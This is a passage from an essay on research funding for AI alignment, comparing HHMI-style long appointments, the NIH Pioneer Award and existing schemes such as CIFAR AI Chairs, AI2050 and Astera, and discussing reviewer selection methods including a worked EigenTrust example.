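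The size of the effect also depends heavily on choices about the control group. A plain comparison of changes in the two groups gives 43% more top papers, while the headline method gives 97%. Ricón trusts the lower figure more because he believes the headline method is more vulnerable to groups that were already on different paths. The paper treats the plain comparison as the vulnerable one. Even 43% would be a large effect for a change in how scientists are paid.

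Azoulay and colleagues anticipated much of this criticism. Before appointment, the HHMI investigators and the prize winners were very similar in the novelty of their topics and the range of journals that cited them, so HHMI had not obviously picked people who were already exploring more. Panels much like HHMI's, often with the same kinds of members, had chosen the prize winners, so HHMI's judges were probably not much better at spotting explorers. Universities nominated the candidates, which makes it less likely that adventurous scientists had selected themselves by applying. Azoulay and colleagues admit that they still cannot rule out that the judges recognise scientists who are about to do great things.

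The point about nominations is the weakest of these replies. As Ricón says, a university that knows what HHMI likes will nominate adventurous scientists anyway, and candidates now apply for themselves. The point about similar panels is stronger, but the prize committees judged people earlier in their careers, so HHMI's reviewers had several more years of work to assess.

The cause of the improvement determines which part of HHMI a funder should copy. If the terms of the appointment produced it, a funder can write those terms into a contract. If it came from choosing the right people, a funder would need reviewers as good as HHMI's, which would be much harder to arrange in alignment research. Both probably contributed, but the study can't show how much each did.

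The comparison is also out of date. Azoulay and colleagues describe the typical NIH project grant as lasting three years, based on grants from 1960 to 2002. Ricón found that fewer than 10% of NIH project grants now last three years or less and that the normal length is five. A biologist today would therefore gain less extra time from an HHMI appointment than investigators did in the 1990s, although HHMI would still differ in its phase-out and likelihood of renewal.

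### The NIH Director's Pioneer Award

The NIH has its own scheme for funding individuals, the Director's Pioneer Award. It gave scientists about $700,000 a year for up to five years, compared with about $1 million a year at HHMI, and chose about 11 people a year. Applicants described the general direction of their research rather than a detailed project. Recipients had to spend half their time on research related to the award.

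An evaluation of the 35 scientists who won the award from 2004 to 2006, which Ricón describes, had a better range of comparison groups than the HHMI study. It compared the winners with finalists who narrowly missed the award, similar scientists on ordinary NIH project grants, randomly chosen project grants and HHMI investigators. Besides citations, it used ratings from 94 experts, who scored up to five of each scientist's best papers, 1,923 in total, for impact and innovation.

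The Pioneers and HHMI investigators were roughly tied for first, followed by the finalists, the matched scientists on project grants, and the random sample. In the experts' ratings, a Pioneer in the bottom quarter of the group did about as well as a matched scientist in the top quarter. About half of the Pioneers' papers appeared in the top 1% of journals, compared with 30% for the matched group. The Pioneers also took longer to publish, as one would expect if they were starting new work.

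Finalists should be the fairest comparison, since the same reviewers almost chose them for the same award, but they had slightly fewer citations than the winners beforehand, which suggests that the reviewers could tell the two groups apart. The gap looked wider after the award, which Ricón thinks is compatible with the award having a real effect. It is also compatible with the reviewers having noticed strengths that the earlier citation counts didn't reflect. The HHMI study has the same problem to a greater degree.

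The award cost a little more than twice as much as an average project grant. The 35 Pioneers published fewer than 300 papers with it, and the same money spread over random project grants would have produced about twice as many, usually with more citations in total. The Pioneers' most-cited papers did better than those from the random grants, but the evaluation gives no figure for top papers per dollar. Anyone who thinks scientific progress depends mostly on a few papers would want that figure before deciding, while those who think it comes from many modest contributions should prefer the project grants.

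Some of the research would have happened without the award. Among applicants who did not get it, 80% pursued at least part of what they had proposed and 24% pursued all of it, using other grants or no funding. In some cases, reviewers had rejected excellent applicants because they expected other funders to support the work. In an earlier set of interviews with 21 Pioneer award winners, 7 had used their freedom to change what they were working on, and 6 thought their project had failed. A programme meant to fund risky research should have some failures, and this failure rate seems healthy.

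Pioneers did about as well as HHMI investigators on most measures, with less money and no more than five years of funding, so HHMI may be more generous than it needs to be. However, the experts rated the HHMI investigators' papers somewhat higher, and HHMI had chosen noticeably younger scientists. This evidence is too limited to show whether the sixth and seventh years of funding are worth the money.

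There is even less evidence about longer commitments. About 1,200 researchers run groups in the NIH's own laboratories, where they do not have to apply for grants. They have won six Nobel Prizes, or about 5 per thousand current researchers, compared with 128 per thousand at HHMI. Ricón offers this only as a rough calculation, because it divides prizes from many decades by the current number of staff. Rigid pay scales also made it hard for the NIH to hire and keep the best people. If anything, the figures suggest that secure funding does not produce great science without good selection. Ricón found little on the effects of Britain's Wellcome investigator awards, and no analysis of whether Canada's now-discontinued seven-year Foundation Grants improved research.

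### From biology to alignment research

Manso's reasoning applies to alignment better than the measured results do, because it does not depend on laboratories or journals. In any field, researchers who expect to lose their income after an early failure have a reason to choose projects that are more likely to succeed. But Manso assumes that the funder can recognise success. If reviewers often mistake dead ends for breakthroughs, late rewards will encourage researchers to please the reviewers, and a longer term will only give them more time to do so.

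The 97% and 43% figures are not reasonable forecasts for alignment because both are based on counts of highly cited papers, and citations are a poorer measure in a small field whose researchers disagree about its problems. A paper in a popular research agenda can collect many citations from people who share its assumptions, while a better paper in an agenda with five researchers gets almost none. Biology is also large enough that its top 1% contains thousands of papers, whereas the top 1% in alignment would contain very few, and one fashionable technique could account for most of them. The expert ratings in the Pioneer evaluation are a more promising model, but it would be nearly impossible to find 94 alignment experts with no stake in the results.

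Much of HHMI's money goes into laboratories that already exist. An investigator can put one student on a risky project while the rest of the group continues with safer work, so a single failure does not leave the laboratory without results. HHMI laboratories also trained almost five times as many future prize winners, on average, as those in the comparison group. Azoulay and colleagues think that adventurous students may have sought out HHMI laboratories, so some of the benefit of an appointment may come from the people it attracts. An alignment theorist working alone would gain time and freedom, but would have no group to spread the risk and no students to continue the work.

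The HHMI study by Azoulay and colleagues compared long funding with shorter funding among people who mostly had secure jobs either way. Moving independent alignment researchers from short grants to seven-year terms would be a much bigger change than any the study measured, and might therefore do more good. But in Manso's model, fear of what happens after a failure stops people from exploring, so a researcher without tenure could remain cautious under the same contract that leads a professor to take risks.

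The four-to-five-year lag is harder to accept in alignment than in biology. AI systems change a lot in five years, and a method that works on today's systems may be useless for later ones. In the example above, exploring was worth 18% over seven periods but only 2% over two, so there is much less reason to risk exploring when a discovery will be useful only briefly. Someone who expects the most important decisions about AI to come within three years should probably put more money into methods that already partly work.

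That argument assumes that such methods exist. If the conventional method in the example succeeded 30% of the time instead of half, the new one would be the better choice even in the first period. A funder who doubts that current techniques will work on much more capable systems therefore has good reason to fund exploration even on a short horizon. But researchers would still choose conventional work if the funder counted a tidy paper as a success whether or not it improved safety.

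A funder could find out more by running its own experiment. Ricón wants science funders to introduce explicit randomization, and long appointments would suit this. Suppose reviewers think 20 finalists are about equally good and there is money for 10. The funder could choose the 10 by lottery and follow both groups. Hidden differences in talent would then not bias the comparison, as they may in the HHMI and Pioneer studies. But the groups would be small. If five of the 10 appointees made a major advance, compared with two of the 10 who missed out, the difference could easily be due to chance. It would take several rounds, or several funders running the same lottery, to learn much.

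## Existing schemes closest to the HHMI model

No funder offers alignment researchers everything HHMI offers biologists, but some schemes come close in some respects. Canada gives AI professors renewable five-year chairs. The Astera Institute, a private American foundation, has supported an alignment researcher outside a university for at least four years. Most other schemes pay for two or three years of work on a stated project, or train people new to the field.

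HHMI employs its investigators for renewable seven-year terms, lets them change topics, reviews their past work and spends about $1.6 million a year on each. The table compares the schemes open to alignment researchers on the same features.

| Scheme | Length | Renewal | Employer | Freedom to change topic | Basis of review | Money per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada CIFAR AI Chairs | 5 years | Yes | University | Wide | Nomination by an AI institute; renewal criteria not stated | About C$114,000 |
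| AI2050 fellowships | 3 years | No repeats among the first 99 fellows | University or nonprofit | Within a stated project | Closed nomination before the award | Up to about $190,000 |
| Astera fellows | Typically several years | No fixed end stated | Astera, in Steven Byrnes's case | Very wide | No formal review stated | Not stated |
| Coefficient Giving, individuals | Mostly under a year | One-off by default | Usually none | Within a plan | Application | Varies |
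| Coefficient Giving, faculty | 2 years in a recent case | New application | University | Within a project | Proposal | About $206,000 for a team |
| Future of Life Institute PhD fellowships | Length of a PhD | Ends with the degree | University | Within the PhD | Academic progress | Tuition and a stipend |
| UK Turing AI Fellowships | Up to 5 years | New competition | University | Within a research programme | Proposal | Varies |
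| AI company fellowships | Usually months | Can lead to a job | Varies | Within a mentor's area | Mentors' judgement | Stipend and computing |

### Canada's AI chairs

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) has run the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs with federal money since 2017. The holders are professors who also belong to one of three national AI institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal or the Vector Institute in Toronto. Each chair funds the professor's research and students for five years (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR welcomes new and renewed Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*).

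The latest round, in May 2026, brought the total to 143 chairs. *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent* (Davidson, 2026) lists 22 new appointments and 20 renewals. It quotes the programme's director, Elissa Strome, saying that its focus "has always been on people", which is close to HHMI's slogan.

Some of the best-known academics in AI safety hold chairs, including Yoshua Bengio, the founder of LawZero, and David Krueger at Mila, and Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud at Vector. Duvenaud's chair was renewed in May. But the scheme covers all of AI, and other chairholders work on drug discovery, self-driving cars or the monitoring of insect populations. CIFAR does not reserve a set number of chairs for safety.

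The May round put C$24 million into 42 chairs, or about C$571,000 each. That is about C$114,000 (roughly US$80,000) a year, about a twentieth of what HHMI spends on an investigator. The C$24 million would more than cover one HHMI investigator for seven years. CIFAR can spend so little because the chairs only help universities pay for professors and their laboratories (Hemmadi, 2026, *Canada’s AI research program names final batch of professors*), so a university still has to want the professor.

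That amount is small for a laboratory with ten students, but alignment theory can be very cheap. John Wentworth was making about $90,000 a year as an independent researcher, not much more than a CIFAR chair provides. If somebody like Wentworth could hold a chair without first getting a faculty job, it would cover most of a modest salary, but not computing or staff.

#### Renewal

In December 2025 CIFAR renewed six chairs and appointed five new ones, bringing renewals across the two rounds to 26. Its announcements name the people it renewed but don't give its criteria, reviewers' opinions or the number of holders it turned down, so a pass rate can't be calculated from them.

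Some chairs appear to end, judging roughly from the totals. CIFAR and the institutes counted 126 chairs in July 2025. The 27 new appointments in December and May would have raised that to 153, but the total after the May round was 143. If the counts are comparable, at least ten people stopped holding chairs in less than a year. Some may have failed a review, and others may have retired or taken jobs elsewhere.

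An alignment researcher's chances also depend on whom the three institutes want to recruit, and even an excellent researcher may not be what the nearest one is looking for. Amii accounted for 32 of the 42 chairs in May, and its chief executive told Hemmadi that it had been recruiting people from outside computer science who could bring AI to their own fields. Its new chairs include a biologist. Vector, where Duvenaud and Grosse work, got only two new chairs.

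CIFAR and the institutes say that, per researcher, the chairs are the third-highest-impact AI research group in the world, behind Google and the Max Planck institutes. This is weak evidence for the scheme, because the chairs include Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Richard Sutton, who had done the work that made them famous long before 2017. Any programme that funded them would have had a high average impact. HHMI's results are hard to interpret for the same reason.

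#### Company posts

CIFAR also lists company affiliations for at least 13 chairs, including Grosse (Anthropic), Jeff Clune (Google DeepMind), Sanja Fidler (NVIDIA) and Joelle Pineau (Cohere). Some of these may be out of date, since CIFAR still lists Michael Bowling with DeepMind, which has closed the Edmonton office he helped to lead.

Clune recently co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a startup trying to build AI that improves itself. Investors valued it at US$4 billion in its first funding round, and CIFAR still renewed Clune's chair in May. HHMI is much stricter than CIFAR about its investigators' outside posts.

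A company affiliation may give an alignment researcher access to models and computing that no university could afford, and it lets them see which safety methods engineers actually use. It also gives them a financial interest in a company whose safety they may need to criticize. CIFAR has little power to insist on independence, because a chair is worth C$114,000 a year and a researcher who had to choose between the two could earn far more from the company.

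### When the federal money nearly ran out

For much of 2025 and early 2026, it was unclear whether the chairs would continue. In July 2025, CIFAR and the three institutes asked the government for another C$186 million over ten years. They warned that they would be unable to recruit after 31 March 2026, according to a Canadian Press report that FIPA, a Canadian privacy group, reposted. The government left the money out of its autumn budget. In January 2026, a spokesperson for the AI minister said that decisions about the chairs would be part of a new national strategy, which had no release date.

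The timing was awkward for career planning. The institutes said academics usually start looking for posts nine to twelve months ahead, so people were already making decisions about 2026–27. In earlier years, chairs had left for Elon Musk's company xAI, ETH Zurich and MIT.

The May round used the last C$24 million of the C$162.2 million that CIFAR administers. Strome told Hemmadi that all existing chairs had funding until at least March 2027, and that funding would continue without a gap if the government extended the programme during the fiscal year. She also said the programme would have been in trouble if there had been no discussion of AI in the previous nine months.

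The government's new strategy, AI for All, will raise the number of chairs from 143 to nearly 200, according to University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization*.

The five-year term protected some people from this uncertainty much better than others. A professor who received a chair in May 2026 had money until 2031 whatever the government did next, but one whose term was about to end could be sure of only ten more months, which is no better than many of the Long-Term Future Fund's stipends. Even a good review record is not much use if the funder has no money for the next term.

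### AI2050

AI2050 offers more money than CIFAR but for less time and with less freedom. Schmidt Sciences, a nonprofit that Eric and Wendy Schmidt founded, uses the program to support people working on what it considers the hard problems of making AI beneficial by 2050. In 2025 it awarded 28 fellows more than $18 million over three years, according to Harvard SEAS's *Schmidt Sciences awards early career fellowships* (2025). That is about $214,000 per fellow per year.

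*Three SCS Faculty Members Named 2026 AI2050 Early Career Fellows* (Kohlhaas, 2026) reports that the 2026 cohort of 22 early-career and six senior fellows will share up to $16 million over three years. That averages up to $571,000 per fellow, or about $190,000 a year, roughly a tenth less than in 2025. The $571,000 happens to match the figure for a CIFAR chair, but it is in US dollars and covers three years instead of five. Fellows may also get extra money for computing and collaborations.

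Schmidt Sciences gives each award for a specific project. Among the 2026 fellows, Francis Bach of the French research institute Inria will build a system for auditing whether the evidence supports an AI's actions. Sahar Abdelnabi, in Tübingen, will study how to stop AI agents from trusting each other too much, according to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. At Carnegie Mellon, Andrea Bajcsy will work on steering the behaviour of general-purpose robots, and Daniel Fried will work on how AI agents can verify each other's commitments.

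These projects are fairly broad, and a sensible funder would presumably tolerate some changes. But if Bach decided after a year that auditing was a dead end and that the real problem lay in how developers train the systems, an AI2050 fellow in that position would probably need to ask the funder before switching, whereas an HHMI investigator would not.

Fellows do not seem to get a second award. Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* lists 99 fellows from 2022 to 2025, and no name appears twice. If renewals were routine, some 2022 fellows should have reappeared by now. However, the funder could extend a project without naming its leader as a fellow again, and an early-career fellow might return years later as a senior one.

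Unlike holders of the Canadian chairs, AI2050 fellows do not have to be professors, which is a clear advantage for this field. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, became a fellow in 2023, and Adam Gleave, who runs the research nonprofit FAR.AI, became one in 2025. Other fellows known for work on AI safety include Stuart Russell, Jacob Steinhardt and Grosse. But Hendrycks and Gleave both lead organizations, and a theorist working alone at home would look out of place among the fellows.

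Such a person could not apply in any case, because Schmidt Sciences chooses fellows through closed nominations. It normally reserves five places a year for senior researchers and 15 for early-career ones. Alignment researchers also compete with people in very different fields. One 2026 award went to Chris Maddison for work on scarce data in drug discovery, and a 2023 senior fellow was a professor of art.

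### Steven Byrnes at Astera

Outside universities, the closest match to an HHMI appointment may be the Astera Institute's support for Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies how to make AI safe if its developers build it to work like a human brain. Astera has funded Byrnes since August 2022, and Byrnes was still listed as a research fellow there in August 2026. Those four years are close to a full CIFAR term.

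Byrnes came to Astera by a route that many independent researchers would recognize. They started blogging about AI safety as a hobby in 2019, while also working and raising children. They then received a grant from Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, and a donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and the winner decides where it goes. The grant covered one year of full-time work. By May 2022 Byrnes had finished a 15-part introduction to the safety of brain-like AI, effectively a book. Astera made its offer that summer.

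Astera therefore chose someone with several years of public work, much as HHMI does. It also hired Byrnes, who described it at the end of 2022 as a new employer. When a funder employs the researcher, it does not face the legal problems of grants to individuals in the same way the Long-Term Future Fund did.

Astera says it occasionally identifies exceptional people and typically supports them for several years so that they can work with "maximum autonomy". It names three current fellows: Byrnes, the neuroscientist Randy O'Reilly and Michael Nielsen, who helped to pioneer quantum computing. Fellows must make everything they produce with Astera's money open, and they may not spend that money on journal publications. The published terms are very short and don't specify a salary, review date or notice period.

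#### What Byrnes did with the time

Byrnes first spent about two years mainly on neuroscience, trying to find out which brain circuits produce compassion and the wish to follow social norms, in the hope that developers could give an AI something similar. At the end of 2022, after months of reading about the hypothalamus, Byrnes still did not know how these instincts worked. A proposed answer came out only at the end of 2024, more than two years into Astera's support. A funder that asked for results after one year would have seen a lot of preparation and no theory.

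In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes (2025) describes a decision to stop puzzling over neuroscience, where returns were diminishing, and apply the results directly to alignment. Byrnes found this much less pleasant, comparing it to wading through waist-deep mud after zipping down a street in 2024. By the end of 2025 there were two rough plans for aligning a brain-like AI, but Byrnes thought both had severe problems that might have no solution.

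Byrnes's move from neuroscience to the harder problem is probably the best argument for the arrangement. The neuroscience was easier and more satisfying, and a researcher who needed another grant would have had a good reason to stay with it. Byrnes could leave it because a year of confusion did not endanger the job. Byrnes was also free to make smaller changes, such as abandoning a piece on what happens when there are many powerful AIs and spending a week on the genetics of personality that turned out to be surprisingly useful later.

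Byrnes published 19 more posts between January and the end of August 2026. One of them, *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, addresses the question that Byrnes had planned to work on that year. It takes about 42 minutes to read, and forum readers gave it 74 points. They gave 382 points to a six-minute post on how different kinds of training could make language models misbehave. Votes are thus a poor substitute for a review, because readers favor a short piece on a popular subject over a long one from the main project.

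Journal articles would be no better as a measure. In a comment on Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects, Byrnes writes that they sometimes consider peer-reviewed journals but always decide against it. They get criticism from colleagues and from long exchanges in online comments. One colleague, Seth Herd, found a mistake in a 2025 draft that led Byrnes to rethink and rewrite it completely.

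#### How much one case can tell a funder

Whether four years of this research has made AI safer depends on whether language models will lead to AI that could run the world by itself, which researchers still dispute. Byrnes expects the methods behind today's language models to level off before that point and brain-like methods to take over eventually. In late 2025 Byrnes admitted that the models had not levelled off yet, and they have improved a great deal since. If language models do reach that point, much of this research will concern a kind of system that nobody builds, or that arrives too late to matter.

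The appointment could still be worthwhile, because few people work on brain-like AI, and if it does arrive, somebody will need to have thought about its goals in advance. If everyone studied the currently dominant systems, the field would be badly prepared for a change. But a funder has to decide how much to spend on preparing for that possibility, and the researcher doing the work is not the right person to ask. Byrnes jokes that nearly everyone in the field thinks many of the others are doing work that would be pointless or harmful if it succeeded.

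It is also unclear from this case what Astera's money added. Byrnes wrote the 15-part introduction on shorter funding, before Astera's support began, and might have kept doing substantial work on a series of grants, with more interruptions. The case does show that at least one alignment researcher stayed productive for several years without deadlines or a university, which some grantmakers doubt is possible.

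Astera finds its fellows itself and supports only a few, so it has not needed to publish rules for refusing people or ending their appointments. Without such rules, a funder copying Astera would have trouble choosing its tenth or twentieth fellow, and Astera's own fellows have to rely on the continued goodwill of the foundation and its founder, Jed McCaleb.

### Shorter grants and fellowships

Coefficient Giving's examples of its short grants to individuals include a consultant exploring new work for three months and a computer science professor taking a one-year sabbatical to look into AI safety. The sabbatical could be a useful trial before a long appointment, since the professor has a job to go back to.

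Coefficient Giving's grants to faculty last longer but are tied to a project. Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi received $412,500 over two years to make AI agents safer, according to the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025). Coefficient Giving also frequently makes multi-year grants to build up the field, averaging about $300,000, according to UC Santa Cruz. Field-building grants pay for things like training, events and online infrastructure, and the multi-year ones go to organizations.

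Coefficient Giving also funds researchers through FAR.AI, which it gave $12 million to make grants. FAR.AI says in *Grantmaking* that it can consider only people nominated by established experts, because it has too few staff to evaluate everyone. Its grants support specific projects, such as one on explaining the decisions of AI systems that play chess and Go better than any human.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, supports doctoral students through its Vitalik Buterin Fellowships. One fellow, Stephen Casper, was a resident at the UK's AI safety institute and contributed to the International AI Safety Report while studying at MIT, according to SCAI's *Stephen Casper* (2025). Casper clearly had considerable freedom, but the fellowship is for a degree, so it helps people at a stage when a PhD stipend would have given them several years of funding anyway.

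The UK's Turing AI Fellowships have offered established researchers up to five years at a British university, the same length as a CIFAR chair. Applicants compete by proposing a research programme. The fellowships are for AI in general, so an alignment researcher would need to persuade a panel whose members mostly work on other topics.

AI companies run their own fellowships. Anthropic's fellows, for example, spend some months on a safety project with company mentors, and some go on to jobs there. Such a programme is a good way to learn and to get hired, but it does not suit someone who wants to spend years on an idea that the company thinks is wrong.

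### What a new funder would have to add

The CIFAR chairs are the closest to HHMI in length and renewal. They are probably also the closest in review, because CIFAR chooses which existing holders to renew and presumably considers what they have done, but its announcements contain nothing as definite as HHMI's limit of five papers. Astera gives researchers the most freedom to change topic and, like HHMI, employs them directly. AI2050 pays the most per person, about an eighth of HHMI's rate.

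A few professors do better by combining schemes. Maddison holds both a CIFAR chair and the new AI2050 fellowship, according to the University of Toronto Department of Computer Science's *Chris Maddison awarded AI2050 fellowship to address data scarcity in drug discovery*. Grosse has also had both, and Poupart has a chair and the Coefficient Giving grant. A chair and an average AI2050 award total about $270,000 a year, a sixth of what an HHMI investigator gets. But the two awards end at different times and only the chair is renewable, so the professor still has to look for money every few years.

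None of the schemes advertises a guaranteed phase-out, meaning a period of continued funding after the funder decides to end its support. The lack of a guarantee matters most for someone like Byrnes, who has no university post to fall back on. Astera's published terms do not specify how long funding would continue after such a decision.

No scheme gives a researcher without a faculty job a fixed term of five years or more. An independent theorist can have the freedom Astera offers if Astera happens to notice them, or can apply for a few months of funding at a time. The longest commitments are available to people who already have the most secure jobs, and the researchers who would gain most from a long appointment mostly have to take short grants.

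## Choosing researchers when few reviewers are neutral

Almost everyone qualified to advise a funder on long appointments has a stake in whom it appoints. A *neutral reviewer* is competent to judge the work, neither collaborates nor competes with its author, and has no stake in the research agenda or the funder. The people who know a candidate's work best are often coauthors, or allies who would benefit if the agenda attracted money. Many of the others compete with the candidate, work for AI companies, or advise the funders who already pay the candidate.

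Larger fields can usually find reviewers from further away. When the Canadian Institutes of Health Research (CIHR), Canada's main public funder of health research, had problems with its peer review, it brought in seven outside experts. Their *International Peer Review Expert Panel report* (Gluckman, Ferguson and colleagues, 2017) recommended using more reviewers from other countries, partly to reduce conflicts of interest. Five of the seven had no past connection with CIHR to declare. The other two declared an advisory board seat that ended in 2003 and a joint research project in 2008. An alignment funder would be very unlikely to find such an independent panel, because the field is so small that researchers in different countries read the same forums and apply to the same donors.

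### Good judges or a clique?

A funder could instead ask people well outside the field, who have no stake in it. But they may be unable to tell good work from a mistake that everyone in a group shares. Byrnes, the Astera fellow who studies brain-like AI, describes this problem in *Tales of rebellion against externally opaque meritocracies* (2026). An outsider who disagrees with a group can't easily tell whether it is "a self-dealing cabal enmeshed in groupthink" or an "externally-opaque meritocracy", whose members judge each other well by standards that outsiders can't follow. To the outsider, both look like people who praise each other and dismiss their critics.

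In most sciences, evidence eventually settles disputes, as it did when geologists who believed in plate tectonics collected enough to convince the doubters. Byrnes's main example of a field without that option is string theory. Existing physics predicts the result of every experiment physicists know how to do, so string theorists had to judge each other's papers on criteria that outsiders did not understand. In 2006, Peter Woit and Lee Smolin called the theory a failure in popular books. Byrnes thinks that the string theorists were right about which approaches were promising, and that the critics persuaded enough department chairs and grant officials to get worse approaches funded.

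Some readers who knew the field disagreed. One thought that the disappointment came mainly from leading physicists, after string theory had gone a long time without connecting to experiment. A former string theorist was glad that other people were working on a rival theory, but suspected that it would turn out to be another form of string theory. Byrnes admits to being less sure of the history than of the physics, and had predicted that people would dispute the examples, since the essay is about such disputes. Another reader objected that if disagreement counts as confirmation, nothing could prove the claim wrong. A funder should have the same worry about a candidate who explains every bad review by saying that the reviewer doesn't understand the agenda.

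Achievements in a neighbouring field don't help much either. String theorists proposed many mathematical conjectures that mathematicians later proved, and critics replied that the string theorists should apply for mathematics grants. Byrnes concedes that this reply is not so irrational. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun are both celebrated AI researchers, but they hold opposite views on whether AI could cause human extinction, so at least one of them is badly wrong. Likewise, an alignment researcher's theorems may show great ability without showing that the work addresses the right problem.

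One reader pointed out that grantmakers have limited attention and expertise, so by default they don't fund work they can't follow. The reader suggested that they be open-minded about research programmes but strict about what each should produce. That seems sensible, although somebody still has to decide what counts as good output in each programme.

### Panels and secret nominators

One small proposal prompted discussion of most of the available selection methods. In *Alignment Fellowship*, a donor on the forum LessWrong considered paying about three people for two years each to work on whatever they saw fit. The donor wanted people who were eager to work on existential risk but spent much of their time on other things because they needed the money.

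Conventionally, an expert panel scores every candidate and picks those with the highest averages. In a divided field, this favours people whom nobody objects to. Suppose five reviewers score two candidates out of ten. One candidate gets 7 from everyone. The other gets 10 from three reviewers and 2 from the two who reject the agenda, and loses with an average of 6.8. That result is right if the two sceptics found a serious error, but wrong if they were defending a rival approach. The average is the same in both cases, so the panel at least has to discuss the reasons behind the scores.

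A commenter on the fellowship proposal suggested using secret nominators instead. The donor would choose about ten knowledgeable, independent-minded people who were unlike each other and were not candidates themselves. Without knowing who the others were, each would name one candidate per place and briefly explain the choice. With three places, that gives up to 30 names. The donor would invite two or three full applications per place, or six to nine in all, and make the final choice.

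A candidate then needs to impress only one nominator, and hardly anyone wastes time applying. The donor liked the secrecy but felt able to make the final choice only on a "vibe-check". Secrecy also keeps outsiders from noticing when a nominator has named a friend, though the funder can deal with that by making nominators declare their connections privately. A harder problem is that nominators only name people they have heard of. AI2050 and FAR.AI already choose from nominations, so a talented person without contacts may be missing from several lists.

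Nominators may also exaggerate. Warren Weaver, who ran the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences programme for over 20 years, wrote notes for the foundation's newer staff on choosing scientists, which Nintil quotes. Weaver observed that people who write references expect everyone else to exaggerate, so they do it too, in fairness to their own candidate. He recommended getting to know a large number of "shrewd and hardheaded scientists" and constantly asking them about young researchers, until the foundation's files contained many opinions that staff could compare. A new funder has no such files, but it could still ask nominators to compare people, for example by asking which of two named researchers they would rather fund, since it is hard to praise both equally when choosing between them.

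### One trusted picker

Another commenter advised the donor to copy the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), which they considered the best funder in the field. JueYan Zhang, a former hedge fund manager, has run it since September 2023. By the commenter's account, the fund's original donor gave Zhang a remit, mostly left him alone, and used regular reports to decide how much more to give. The fund now pools money from several donors. It has raised more than $30 million and committed to more than 150 grants, according to Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund*. The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that it grants roughly $10 million a year with a staff of one.

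A single picker can act quickly and back someone who would split a committee, and donors know whom to blame if the grants go badly. But the fund shares any blind spot the picker has, and a picker with a good reputation tends to gain influence elsewhere. Manifund's *@JueYan* lists Zhang as chair of the investment committee at Founders Pledge, a board member of Rethink Priorities and a grantor for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Schmidt Sciences' *JueYan Zhang* places him on the AI team of the foundation, which runs AI2050. This isn't improper, since funders naturally want advice from people with good judgement, but a researcher whose work doesn't appeal to one person may have fewer separate chances than there are funders.

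AISTOF's method also suits its purpose of filling urgent gaps. The 46 grants it has made through Manifund average about $100,000, so it can usually afford a mistake. A seven-year appointment costs far more and is hard to end early, so a second opinion is more worth waiting for.

### A community vote

The donor's own plan was to hold a vote. Every member of the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research linked to LessWrong, would have one vote, which they could delegate to somebody else. Members could nominate anyone in the world, including themselves, and the top three would win.

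Commenters mostly disliked the idea of a vote. They expected campaigning to replace applications, so losers would still waste their time. The winners would also tend to be people whom the voters overrated, because choosing the highest of many unreliable scores favours candidates whose scores are too high. A vote might work once, but if the forum gave out money every year, people would start joining it and writing for it in order to win.

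Byrnes's essay cites Wentworth's argument that a field stays healthy roughly when its median researcher can tell good work from bad, and Byrnes adds that this researcher must also care enough to say so. Letting more people judge also tends to lower the median. Forum readers already favour Byrnes's short posts on popular subjects over the main research. They gave this essay 243 points, according to Byrnes's profile, although Byrnes wrote it quickly and does not consider it especially good.

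### EigenTrust

One way to improve a vote is to give more weight to people whose judgement others respect. A commenter proposed that the fellowship do this with EigenTrust. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed the method for file-sharing networks in which some users uploaded fake files (*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, 2003). They assumed that users who supply good files are also likely to be honest about other users.

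Each person's weight depends on the ratings they receive, and each rating counts in proportion to the weight of the person who gave it. This is circular, so the method starts with a guess and repeats a calculation until the weights settle. First, it treats negative ratings as zero and scales each person's ratings to add up to 1, so that nobody gains influence by handing out huge scores. Call the share of person *i*'s ratings that goes to person *j* *c*ᵢⱼ, and person *i*'s current weight *t*ᵢ. In every round, each person passes on their whole weight in proportion to their ratings:

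new *t*ⱼ = Σᵢ *c*ᵢⱼ × old *t*ᵢ

Suppose Ana gives 80% of her rating to Ben and 20% to Cora, and Ben gives all of his to Ana. Cora and Dev rate only each other. Everyone starts with a weight of 25%. After one round, Ana has 25%, Ben 20%, Cora 30% and Dev 25%. In each round, a fifth of Ana's weight goes to Cora, and none of it comes back. After ten rounds Cora and Dev hold 84% of the weight, and their share approaches 100% as the rounds continue, even though Ana thought only moderately well of Cora and neither Ana nor Ben rated Dev.

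To limit this, Kamvar and colleagues add a fixed set of trusted starters. In each round, people pass on only part of their weight according to their ratings. A fraction *a* of all the weight goes back to the starters, with person *j* receiving a share *p*ⱼ of it:

new *t*ⱼ = (1 − *a*) × Σᵢ *c*ᵢⱼ × old *t*ᵢ + *a* × *p*ⱼ

The table gives the final weights with *a* at 0.2 and two starters who share that fifth equally.

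| Person | No trusted starters | Starters: Ana and Ben | Starters: Ana and Cora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0% | 37% | 20% |
| Ben | 0% | 34% | 13% |
| Cora | 50% | 16% | 37% |
| Dev | 50% | 13% | 30% |

With Ana and Ben as the starters, Cora and Dev end up with about 30% of the weight instead of all of it. They still gain by endorsing only each other. If Cora had rated Ana instead of Dev, Cora would have had 8% and Dev nothing. Raising *a* to 0.5 would cut the pair's share to 9%, but the result would mostly reflect the funder's choice of starters. That choice also matters a great deal, since replacing Ben with Cora gives the pair two-thirds of the weight. Kamvar and colleagues stress that no starter should belong to a colluding group, and leave how to choose starters to later research.

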